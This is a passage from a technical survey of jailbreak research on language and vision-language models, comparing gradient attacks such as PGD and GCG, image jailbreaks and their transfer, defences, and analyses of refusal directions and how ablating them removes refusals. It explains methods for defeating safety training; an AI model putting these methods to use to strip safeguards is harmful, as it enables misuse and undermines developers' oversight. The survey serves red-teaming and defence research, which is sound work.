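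The success rates are weak evidence. PGD and GCG differ by only four requests, and GBDA's 40% may be little better than no attack at all, since Vicuna scored 30% by phrase matching without any attack in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. The main result is the gap between GBDA and PGD, which is large enough to hold despite these weaknesses. The two methods take almost the same number of steps per second, so the improvement must come from how PGD searches.

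It is less clear which parts of PGD account for its performance. Geisler and colleagues removed its components in turn and measured the mean cross-entropy of the compliant opening on Vicuna. With only the simplex projection, it was 0.092. Adding the flexible length lowered it to 0.085, and adding the entropy projection lowered it to 0.078. The standard errors are between 0.009 and 0.014, so these differences are too small to reliably distinguish the three versions. A loss of 0.092 corresponds to a 91.2% probability of the opening, and a loss of 0.078 to 92.5%. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of the gain over GBDA to the choice of relaxation. The entropy projection might matter more on a model that is harder to attack, since the loss on Vicuna was already close to zero without it.

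### Variants with a different geometry

A group at Florida State University has since proposed two alternatives. Regularised relaxation, which Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, introduced, gives up the simplex and optimises embeddings directly. The trouble with rounding an embedding attack is that the vectors drift far from all the tokens, so that the nearest token has little to do with the vector it replaces. Chacko and colleagues found that Llama 2's token embeddings cluster tightly around their average, ē. They therefore add a penalty for distance from that average, and each step becomes

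e_new = e − α∇L − αλ(e − ē)

where λ sets the strength of the pull. The penalty acts like a soft version of a perturbation radius. It keeps the vectors in the region where tokens are, though it does not draw them towards any particular token, and the attack rounds only once, at the end.

Chacko and colleagues implemented the pull as weight decay, which shrinks the vectors a little at every step. Weight decay raised the success rate from 19.5% to 58.5% on Vicuna, but only from 33% to 40.5% on Llama 2. Schwinn and colleagues' embedding attack, rounded in the same way, succeeded 6% of the time on Llama 2, so most of the improvement over that attack must have come from other changes to the optimisation.

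The second alternative keeps the simplex but changes how the search moves through it. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, multiply the weights instead of adding to them:

pᵢ = xᵢ · exp(−η gᵢ) / Z

Here xᵢ is the old weight, gᵢ its gradient, η the step size and Z the total we divide by so that the new weights sum to one. The earlier example had weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), gradient (−0.6, −0.4, 0.6) and a step size of 0.5. Multiplying the weights by their factors, about 1.35, 1.22 and 0.74, and dividing by the total gives (0.65, 0.29, 0.06). PGD's first projection gave (0.7, 0.3, 0).

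Both updates are designed to lower the loss without moving the mixture too far from the old one, but they measure distance differently. PGD uses straight-line distance. Exponentiated gradient descent uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between probability distributions that depends on ratios, so moving a weight from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as a large change. Biswas and colleagues present it as an advantage that the weights stay positive without a separate projection, although dividing by the total is in fact the projection that goes with this distance. Because the weights stay positive, no token ever drops out of the mixture. Biswas and colleagues therefore add a term to the loss that rewards a large top weight in each position, and the mixtures became more concentrated with their extra terms in place.

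They also prove that the method converges to a point where the gradient is zero if the loss is smooth and the steps are small enough. The proof does not cover the version in their experiments, which uses a more elaborate step rule. It also applies only to the relaxed loss, not to the prompt after rounding.

Both papers use the same 200 requests, 50 from each of four datasets, and count a reply as harmful only if two different judges agree:

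| Model | GCG | PGD | Rounded embedding attack | Exponentiated gradient descent | Regularised relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 13.5% | 8.5% | 6.0% | 20.5% | 38.0% |
| Vicuna | 25.5% | 29.5% | 19.0% | 31.5% | 63.0% |
| Mistral | 49.5% | 46.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% | 67.0% |
| Falcon | 47.5% | 25.0% | 19.5% | 50.5% | 54.5% |
| MPT | 43.0% | 24.5% | 20.5% | 45.5% | 52.0% |

The figures for the first three methods are identical in the two papers, so the papers report one experiment with two new methods added. The 2025 paper compares exponentiated gradient descent with the three older methods but not with the group's own regularised relaxation, which did better on every model.

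PGD probably deserves a better score than it gets here. Every method ran for the same number of steps, 250 in Chacko and colleagues' paper. That is few for a method whose steps take so little computation. In the 2024 experiment, PGD took about 1,700 steps per request in a minute of averaged time. The group also had to write its own version of PGD because the original code was not public. The pseudocode in Geisler and colleagues' paper reverses the test in the entropy projection, and a program that followed it literally would leave (0.7, 0.3, 0) unchanged. Biswas and colleagues remark that the error from the relaxation remained large despite the projection, which such a mistake would cause, although there may be another explanation.

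### Continuous against discrete search

PGD and GCG perform roughly equally well in more recent comparisons. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) ran both attacks on 200 requests and scored the replies with the HarmBench classifier. They tested each attack with the usual objective, which targets a compliant opening, and with a new one that rewards replies a judge model classifies as harmful.

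| Model | PGD, compliant opening | GCG, compliant opening | PGD, judge's reward | GCG, judge's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 56% | 57% | 82% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 54% | 63% | 84% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 17% | 32% | 22% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57% | 35% | 69% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 87% | 86% | 94% | 95% |

With the usual objective, neither PGD nor GCG is consistently better. PGD is far ahead on Llama 3 and far behind on Llama 2. With the new objective, GCG leads on all five models, though mostly by a few points. The conditions were not quite equal. PGD could change text on both sides of the request, while GCG could only add a suffix. But GCG's reward came from the same classifier that scored the final replies, while PGD had to use a smaller judge to save memory. Both attacks nearly always succeed on Vicuna, so its results don't help compare them. Llama 2 is the hardest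 of the five models to attack, and GCG was clearly better on it.

These results come from PGD's own developers, but *Claudini* (2026) offers an independent test. It gave 33 attack methods the same amount of computation, counted in arithmetic operations, and had each search for a short prompt that makes a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. The test includes no harmful requests and measures only how well each method searches. Averaged over five models, GCG reached a loss of 4.43 and PGD 4.44. PGD was better on two models and GCG on three. ADC, another continuous relaxation, reached 4.47. The best existing method, a descendant of GCG, reached 3.23.

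So PGD's tenfold advantage of 2024 disappeared when the researchers counted operations instead of seconds. The task may be part of the reason. Geisler and colleagues' PGD gives extra weight to the first token of the opening, which safety training makes unlikely. The *Claudini* researchers removed this weighting because it has no purpose with random tokens. Tuning also favoured GCG, the discrete method. An automated search for better settings reduced GCG's loss to 3.26, while PGD was not among the 12 tuned methods that did well enough to reach the final test.

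The other relaxations did much worse. GBDA and PEZ both ended with a loss of about 11, and regularised relaxation, the best method in its developers' own experiments, came second to last with 16.48. The two results for regularised relaxation are hard to reconcile. Forcing a model to output ten random tokens requires precise control, which a method that rounds only once may be unable to provide. A jailbreak needs less precision, because many different suffixes may make a model comply. The developers' comparison also includes no figures for requests without an attack, so some of the success in their experiments may not be due to the optimisation.

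*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026), which proposes a different kind of attack, describes continuous methods as unreliable once converted to tokens and often unable to force a particular opening. For this it cites only the two papers that introduced GBDA and COLD-Attack, and COLD-Attack came last in *Claudini*'s test. The criticism is fair for those two methods, but PGD and ADC did as well as GCG. Continuous search also seems worth developing further. In the *Claudini* project, AI agents wrote new attack methods by recombining existing ones, and the best of these built on ADC and reached a loss of 1.85, well below any method designed by people.

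### Transfer to other models

Geisler and colleagues did not test in 2024 whether their prompts also work on other models. The Florida State group did test transfer, first with regularised relaxation and then with exponentiated gradient descent, in a longer paper by Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*. They optimised a suffix for each request on one model and gave the same text to the others:

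| Suffix optimised on | Method | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Falcon | Mistral | MPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Regularised relaxation | – | 24.5% | 13.0% | 38.5% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 | Exponentiated gradient descent | – | 23.0% | 20.5% | 47.0% | 26.5% |
| Vicuna | Regularised relaxation | 15.0% | – | 15.5% | 43.0% | 19.5% |
| Vicuna | Exponentiated gradient descent | 16.5% | – | 24.5% | 49.0% | 29.0% |

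A transferred suffix's success depends more on the model that receives it than on the model it was optimised on. Mistral complied most often in every row, and it was also the most vulnerable model when attacked directly. Even the crude rounding of an embedding attack succeeded on it 30% of the time. Much of the apparent transfer to Mistral may therefore reflect a general tendency to comply. On Llama 2, suffixes that exponentiated gradient descent had found on Vicuna worked for 16.5% of requests, not far below the 20.5% for suffixes optimised on Llama 2 itself. Either these suffixes exploit something the two models share (Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama model), or optimising on Llama 2 itself gained little in so few steps. Testing random suffixes would help to separate these explanations.

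Biswas and colleagues also optimised one suffix for all 50 requests in a dataset. On Vicuna, this universal suffix succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 31.5% for suffixes fitted to each request. On Falcon, it succeeded half as often as the individual suffixes. They measured these rates on the same requests they used in the search, so the figures do not show how well a universal suffix works on new requests.

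Results on closed models depend on the model's age. Suffixes from Llama 2 succeeded on 21% of requests to GPT-3.5, and suffixes from Vicuna on 20%. Zou and colleagues reported a much higher rate for GCG in 2023, but they allowed several tries per request and used a more lenient judge, so the two results give little evidence about which method transfers better. On GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Claude, Biswas and colleagues report only "limited success" and give no rates. They suggest that newer alignment techniques or architectures may make models more resistant to transferred prompts.

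## Attacking through images in vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. PGD works on such a model almost the same way as on an image classifier, because an attacker can change pixels by small amounts and doesn't have to round the result to tokens. The attack is an ordinary image file, which anyone can upload through a chat window. Optimising the image requires the model's weights, or those of a model similar enough to substitute for it.

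### From pixels to the language model

Most open vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder, usually a version of CLIP (a network trained to match images with captions), turns the image into a list of feature vectors. A small network called the projector converts these into vectors of the same length as token embeddings. The language model then processes them alongside the text embeddings. In MiniGPT-4, a 2023 open model built on Vicuna, an image takes up as many positions as 32 text tokens.

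An image attack is therefore an indirect embedding attack. The attacker cannot choose the 32 vectors freely, because some image has to produce them. If e(x) stands for the numbers that the encoder and projector compute from image x, the gradient for pixel value i is

∂L/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂L/∂eⱼ) · (∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ)

where L is the loss on the text the attacker wants. The first factor is the gradient that an embedding attack would follow. The second measures how much each of those numbers changes with the pixel. PGD then steps against this gradient and clips each pixel, as it does for an image classifier.

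Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so ε = 16/255 allows a change of up to 16 levels in either direction. The result must also stay within that range, so a value of 250 can end up anywhere from 234 to 255. Saving the image rounds each value to a whole level, which moves it by at most half a level, a small fraction of the 16 allowed.

The pixel limit matters to an attacker who wants to hide an attack in a picture that someone else will upload. A user who wants to jailbreak a model can start from random noise and set no limit.

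### Weak attacks or robust models

Before GCG, researchers could rarely break a safety-trained chatbot with optimised text. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) investigated whether this was because the models were robust or the attacks were weak. They tested two text attacks, GBDA and a discrete search called ARCA. Each could change 30 tokens of a conversation to make a model produce a short toxic phrase. On Vicuna, ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time and GBDA at most 1%. On GPT-2, an older model without safety training, ARCA reached 84%.

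The attacks' failure on Vicuna is poor evidence that safety training made it robust, because these attacks usually miss adversarial inputs that exist. Carlini and colleagues showed this by building test cases for GPT-2 that they knew had solutions. The word "Barack", for example, almost always leads to "Obama", but a suitable context in front of it can make a closing bracket more likely. They tried up to a million token sequences in front of such a word and noted which ones produced a rare continuation. The attacks then had to find any sequence with the same effect. ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens to change, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%.

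PGD on images succeeded every time against three open models, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter. The attack started from random noise and could change the image almost without limit, but small changes were enough. LLaVA needed the smallest. The paper calls it ten times more vulnerable than the others, but the average distances it reports for them are only three to four and a half times as large as LLaVA's.

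Both experiments counted an attack as successful whenever the toxic phrase appeared in the reply, even when Vicuna swore and then explained that it was joking. This lenient rule applied to both text and image attacks, so it cannot explain the gap between success rates of 8% and 100%.

### One image for many requests

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for a single image that would weaken a model's refusals in general. (Xiangyu Qi also led the 2024 study of how safety-trained models begin their replies.) They used PGD to make MiniGPT-4 likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences, without including any requests in the search. They then paired the image with 40 harmful requests, drew ten replies to each and judged the replies by hand. The control was an ordinary photograph of a panda, which also served as the starting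 point for every attack with a pixel limit. The table gives the share of replies that complied:

| Input | Attacks on identity groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Optimised image, ε = 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Optimised image, ε = 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Optimised image, ε = 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
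| Optimised image, no limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Optimised text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

The optimised images raised compliance in every category, including two that the 66 sentences did not cover. But MiniGPT-4 already complied with 20% to 50% of requests when given the panda image.

A larger pixel limit did not always make the attack more successful. Two of the columns peak at 32/255, even though every image allowed at that limit is also allowed at 64/255. PGD was lowering the loss on 66 sentences, and a lower loss on those is only loosely related to compliance with other requests. The last column is also noisy because it seems to contain just three requests, judging by its percentages.

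The text attack optimized 32 tokens, the same number of positions as the image, to minimize the same loss. It took about 12 times as much computation and still ended with a higher loss than the most tightly limited image. Qi and colleagues did not conclude that text is inherently safer, since a better search might narrow the gap.

The attack also worked on a version of LLaVA built on Llama-2-13B-Chat, which had undergone more thorough safety training. On 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, an optimised image raised the share of toxic replies from 9.2% to 52.3%.

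### Transfer between models

An attacker who doesn't have a closed model's weights would need an image that transfers from an open model. Qi and colleagues found some transfer among their three models. An image optimised on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic replies from 34.2% to 57.5% on InstructBLIP, which contains Vicuna as MiniGPT-4 does, but only from 9.2% to 17.9% on LLaVA. These figures are for the best of several images, and a toxic reply is not necessarily a useful answer to a harmful request.

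Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, ran a much larger test on more than 40 open models. They optimised the images with Adam, another gradient method, instead of PGD, and had Claude 3 Opus grade how harmful and how helpful each reply was. Every image broke the model it was optimised on in fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the underlying language model had received safety training. The images almost never worked on other models, even those with the same encoder or the same language model. Optimising one image against eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking one, and the resulting image broke all eight but still failed on models outside the group.

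Only near-copies of a model were vulnerable to the same image. In one experiment, four models started from identical weights and differed only in how much additional data they were trained on. An image optimised on the first model scored about 87.5% on that model and between 40% and 60% on the other three, compared with about 15% before the attack. Further training of a single model also gradually weakened the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues reached a near-maximal score on most targets by attacking eight closely related models together, but an attacker is unlikely to have that many close variants of a closed model.

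They also questioned an earlier report of successful transfer. When they gave the target model the request from one of that report's published examples without any image, the reply was almost the same.

It is still unclear why text attacks transfer better than image attacks. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images give the search too much freedom. They estimate that there are at most about 10^100 suffixes of 20 tokens, but about 10^2,000,000 images of the size they used, so a search can easily find an image that works only on the models under attack.

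Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer a geometric explanation. Suppose a network turns its input into an internal vector φ of H numbers and outputs w · φ. A second network could rotate φ, rotate w to match, and compute the same outputs. Any change to the input would then affect both networks equally, but a change δ to the internal vector would shift the first output by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ, where Q is a rotation matrix. If δ is the best attack of its size on the first network and Q is random, the ratio of the second shift to the first averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√H. For H = 4,096 that is 1/64, so the attack has almost no effect on the second network, and half the time it shifts the output in the wrong direction.

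The proof does not cover images directly, because two models given the same picture receive the same input. Gupta and colleagues argue that images still behave like internal changes, because each model's projector represents them differently. Their experiments support this. When they skipped the encoder and projector and optimised the vectors that enter the language model, the attacks did transfer between vision-language models. Embedding attacks on text-only models transferred between fine-tuned versions of one Llama 3 model, but hardly at all between models trained by different developers.

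Better methods have since made image attacks transfer more successfully between models. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* that an image optimised on one open model raised average compliance on five others from 6% to 52%, partly because they also reworded the requests. Schaeffer and colleagues had warned in 2024 that their failed attempts at transfer did not rule it out. A developer who keeps a model's weights secret therefore cannot rely on attacks failing to transfer.

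### Defences

Some defences, such as circuit breakers, act inside the language model, and researchers have also tested circuit breakers against PGD attacks on images. Most work on defending against image attacks instead protects the encoder or cleans the image before it reaches the encoder.

FARE and Sim-CLIP, two defences of the first kind, train CLIP on attacked images while keeping its features close to the original ones. The new encoder then fits into an existing model without further training. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that this requirement limits the protection. They took an encoder that had learned from attacked images throughout its training on a web-scale collection of captioned pictures, and trained a LLaVA model around it. In a second version, they also trained the projector and language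 model on images that PGD had altered. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of questions about images, with the strongest attack at ε = 8/255:

| Encoder | Rest of the model trained on attacked images? | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 54.6% | 0% |
| CLIP | Yes | 36.5% | 0% |
| FARE | No | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Web-scale robust encoder | No | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Web-scale robust encoder | Yes | 49.4% | 30.2% |

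Most of the improvement comes from the encoder. Training the rest of the model on attacked images helped a little when the encoder was already robust. With ordinary CLIP as the encoder, the same training lowered accuracy by 18 points and gave no protection.

The questions in this test are harmless, and the attack only tries to make the answers wrong. Malik and colleagues report that their robust models also produced substantially less toxic text under white-box image jailbreaks, although they had not trained the models for this. This protection may not hold against an attack that can change the image without limit. Qi and colleagues objected in 2023 that adversarial training assumes small changes to an image, while a jailbreak image can look like anything.

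Defences that clean the image do not depend on a pixel limit in the same way. DiffPure adds noise to an image, then uses a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, to restore a natural-looking picture. In Qi and colleagues' tests on MiniGPT-4, it cut the share of toxic replies to an attack image with no limit on pixel changes from 66% to between 31% and 34%, about the level for an ordinary image. It was less reliable against the attack image with the smallest changes, cutting the share from 53.6% to between 37.5% and 49.8%, depending on the amount of noise. The researchers did not test images optimised to survive DiffPure, which they expected to be more effective. *CoDefend* (2025) trains the diffusion model on pairs of attacked and clean images and adds an optimised prompt, but its experiments cover captioning and question answering rather than jailbreaks.

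Random noise alone can also help. Malik and colleagues found that it raised the accuracy of an unprotected LLaVA model under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, even when the attacker averaged the loss over many noisy copies of the image. Attacked images are fragile, and noise brought their features closer to those of the clean image, raising the cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71 (1 means the vectors point the same way). But the defence failed against attackers who had full knowledge of it and adapted to it.

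### What images reveal about text attacks

MiniGPT-4 leaves Vicuna's weights unchanged, so the image attacks succeeded against essentially the same language model on which ARCA and GBDA had failed more than 90% of the time. The text attacks had failed largely because text is hard to search, and the model's refusals were weaker than those failures suggested.

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would also succeed. They could not prove this, because an image can produce vectors that match no text, so an image that defeats the model's refusals does not show that any text would. The GCG text attack appeared shortly afterwards and largely confirmed the conjecture, although stricter judges have since lowered its score on Vicuna.

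The same inference is less secure for models whose developers retrain the language model when they add vision, as LLaVA's did. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this training can erode refusals, so an image attack may succeed against a language model that is already less safe than the text-only original. To separate the effect of retraining from the effect of the image, researchers need to attack the same weights through both text and images.

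## What the attacks show about safety fine-tuning

An optimiser can easily undo a model's refusals, which might suggest that safety fine-tuning is superficial. "Superficial" could mean that the harmful knowledge is still in the model, that refusal depends on a small part of the model's computation, or that neural networks in general lack robustness to optimised inputs. Only the second is a criticism of how developers teach models to refuse. Refusal training does not try to delete knowledge, so it has not failed if the knowledge remains. And if all neural networks are vulnerable to optimised inputs, the weakness is not specific to safety training.

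### Knowledge that training leaves behind

When a model under attack gives accurate instructions, the information must come from its weights, unless the attacker supplied it. Accuracy is hard to check for a jailbreak, because someone has to judge whether the instructions would work. Unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget a subject, allows a cleaner test because researchers can check the result with factual questions.

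In the preprint of *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 2 that Eldan and Russinovich had fine-tuned in 2023 to forget Harry Potter. They asked 55 short-answer questions and checked the replies for the right keywords. The original Llama 2 answered 19 correctly (34.5%) and the unlearned model 2 (3.6%). Schwinn and colleagues then fitted a single added vector, shared across all the questions, to make the unlearned model begin its replies by agreeing to answer. The target openings did not contain the answers. Under this attack, the unlearned model answered 17 questions correctly (30.9%).

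The recovery looks almost complete partly because the attacked model had many more chances to answer. The 34.5% comes from one try per question, whereas under attack a question counted as answered if the keyword appeared in any of the replies the researchers collected. They also read answers from the model's intermediate layers, which an ordinary user never sees. With the last layer alone, the best result was 25.5%.

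Sampling many replies raises the score even without an attack. When Schwinn and colleagues sampled 100 replies per question from the unlearned model, it scored 27.8%. Combining sampling with the attack raised this to 38.2%, more than the original model scored with one reply. They did not report the original model's score with 100 replies, or how often a model not trained on the books would produce a keyword by chance. The experiment is good evidence that testing a single reply badly understates how much knowledge an unlearned model retains, but weak evidence that embedding attacks are especially good at recovering it.

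A second experiment used invented facts, which makes guessing less of a problem. The researchers taught these facts to Llama 2, then used two methods to make it unlearn some of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the model's words and the correct answers was 0.28 after one method and 0.26 after the other. Embedding attacks raised both scores to about 0.5. Some of this overlap will come from common words rather than recovered facts.

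A developer who wants a model not to know something can instead leave the material out of its training data. This should work best for narrow facts that the model cannot infer from the rest of its training. It would probably be less effective against a skill such as hacking, which draws on general programming ability that developers want to keep.

An attacker who gets past a refusal can reach everything the model knows, but changing the input vectors cannot recover whatever the removal kept the model from learning. Someone with the weights could still train the model on that material.

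### The first tokens of a reply

Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. They explain that people who write example replies for training don't write half of a harmful answer and then a refusal. Developers also train models on the models' own replies, but a model that has learned to open with an apology almost never produces a harmful opening, so there are no later harmful tokens to penalise. In the extreme case, training would reduce the probability of a harmful reply's first token to 0 and leave the probability of each later token, given the tokens before it, at 1. The whole reply would then have a probability of 0, but the model would still complete it if someone supplied the first token.

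The same pattern helps explain why fine-tuning removes refusals so quickly. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps and to 87.9% after six. The gradients were largest at the first few tokens, and the probabilities of those tokens changed most. When the researchers penalised changes to the first five tokens especially strongly, full fine-tuning on the same examples produced harmful answers 4.6% of the time instead of 88.9%. This penalty could help a company that runs fine-tuning for its customers, but someone with their own copy of the weights could leave it out.

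Qi and colleagues also tried to deepen the training itself. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 256 examples in which a refusal often follows the beginning of a harmful answer, mixed with ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities. The table shows how often four attacks then succeeded on the same set of 330 requests:

| Attack | Original model | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
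| First 40 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| GCG | 36.5% | 18.4% |

Training on a small amount of additional data almost stopped attacks that supply the opening of the model's reply, and it made the model only slightly less useful on ordinary requests. That weakness came from gaps in the earlier training examples. The same training only halved GCG's success rate.

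Newer training can also affect tokens later in a reply. Kumar and colleagues measured how strongly their staged version of DPO suppresses the tokens of unsafe replies. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

A model that continues a harmful reply may still represent it internally as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested this by inserting, mid-reply, the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. The model's internal state at these tokens separated harmful from harmless replies well, and the separation improved further into the reply. The state at the model's own most recent token gave a much weaker signal. After the opening, the link between recognising harm and refusing seems to fade more than the recognition itself.

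### A direction for refusal

Other researchers have looked for refusal inside the model rather than in its replies. At each token position, a language model carries a vector that every layer reads and adds to. The values of this vector are the model's activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged the activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

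r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

They did this for every layer and for several positions after the instruction, then kept the one difference that controlled refusal best. Dividing it by its length gives a direction r̂. To remove the direction from an activation x, they subtracted the part of x that lies along it:

x_new = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

For example, if r̂ is (0.6, 0.8) and x is (2, 1), then r̂ · x is 2. Subtracting 2 · (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to r̂. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and the operation deletes one.

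Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the refusal direction at every layer made the models answer harmful requests that they had refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, and its response described yoga as potentially dangerous. Permanently editing the weights has the same effect as removing the direction while the model runs, and it barely changed scores on most tests of general ability.

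The edit worked better in some cases than in others. On the HarmBench requests, it raised the success rate on Qwen 7B from 7.0% to 79.2%. Without its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation, the edited Llama-2-7B complied with 79.9% of requests. With the system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, it complied with only 22.6%. Llama 2 could evidently still withhold harmful replies after the edit removed its refusal direction.

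The refusal direction also connects these findings to attacks on the input. Arditi and colleagues examined an adversarial suffix that works on Qwen 1.8B. With the suffix added, the activations for harmful requests had about as little of the refusal direction as those for harmless requests. Random suffixes of the same length did not have this effect. The parts of the model that contribute most to the direction had also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This plausibly explains how an optimised input defeats refusal, but the evidence comes from one suffix and one small model.

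Researchers have found directions not only for refusal but for many other things that models learn, including sentiment, humour, truth and the language of a text. If one direction is enough to control many learned behaviours, finding one for refusal does not show that safety training barely changes the model, or that models learn refusal less thoroughly than other behaviours.

### More than one direction

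A direction whose removal disables refusal need not be the only one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such directions by gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. They looked for sets of perpendicular directions b₁ to bₙ such that every mixture

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with no negative λ

also controls refusal. These mixtures form a cone. The search was itself a form of PGD: after each gradient step, a projection made the directions perpendicular again. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although directions drawn from the larger cones failed more often. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, bigger models supported cones of more dimensions.

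Perpendicular directions can still belong to one mechanism, because removing one in an early layer may weaken another in a later layer. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also searched for directions that can each be removed without changing the strength of the others at any layer. They found several, each of which disabled refusal far more often than a random direction did. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together worked better than removing the difference of averages. Text inputs can also suppress these directions, and GCG suffixes optimised to suppress one of them succeeded 36% of the time. The researchers caution that they used the same target replies in every search, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

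Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal, such as refusing to help with a crime, declining to give professional advice and asking for missing information. The directions differed considerably. Their cosine similarities, which would be 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, were typically between 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers then removed each direction in turn and measured how many refusals of all kinds disappeared:

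| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one kind of refusal (lowest to highest) | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0–14.1% |
| From a mixture of all eleven | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Removing a direction taken from one kind of refusal usually had little effect on the other kinds, while removing the mixed direction eliminated most refusals in all three models. This may explain why Arditi and colleagues got strong results in 2024, since they had drawn their harmful instructions from four datasets. It is unclear why removing the direction for general safety refusals eliminated only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals in this pooled test, when Joad and colleagues write that it made refusals of harmful requests collapse.

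Adding any of the eleven directions made the models refuse more. Joad and colleagues conclude that all eleven act like one shared control over whether the model refuses, while the choice of direction changes the style of the refusal. At the strengths they tabulate, the models refused nearly every request, including harmless ones, so these figures could not have revealed a difference between directions in how often the models refused. The researchers report the same pattern at lower strengths.

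Recognising harm and refusing also appear to be separate. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the instruction and another for refusal at the tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Refusal can also fail without a direct change along the refusal direction. According to *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), steering a model towards a compliant persona suppresses refusals, although the persona direction is fairly close to perpendicular to the refusal direction (cosine similarity of −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model).

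Why would refusals of so many different requests share so much? Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces this to the repeated openings of refusals, which ties the geometry to Qi and colleagues' first tokens. For a refusal that begins with token r, the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's activation is

g = −w_r + Wp

where W is the matrix that turns activations into token scores, w_r is its column for token r, and p holds the model's current next-token probabilities. If every refusal in the training data begins with "I", every example contributes the same term −w_r. The training then pushes the activations for very different requests in much the same direction.

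Labunets tested this on OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, by teaching it to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The number of different openings used in the refusals ranged from one to 16 across runs. He compared the models at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions. When the openings were more varied, the changes in activation were spread over more dimensions, and removing a single direction undid less of the refusal. So part of the brittleness may come from stock phrasing, which developers could change easily. However, the evidence is from one small model, and Labunets did not test an attacker who removes several directions.

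Together, these studies support the claim that refusal depends on a small part of the computation, if "small" means a handful of dimensions rather than exactly one. They tested open models, most with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for larger models or the leading closed ones.

### How much text a free vector can force

The remaining explanation for the attacks' success has nothing to do with safety. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much text an attacker can dictate by changing a model's input vectors. He worked mainly with Pythia, a family of models that had only been through pretraining. He took a context of random tokens, let an optimiser change the vectors of the first few tokens without any limit on the size of the change, and tried to make the model continue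 with a random sequence of his choosing. The longest sequence he could force half the time grew in proportion to the number of vectors under his control:

t_max = κ · a

Here a is the number of controlled vectors and κ is the number of output tokens that each of them can force.

| Model | Numbers per vector | Output tokens forced per vector (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 24 |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 70 |
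| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 128 |
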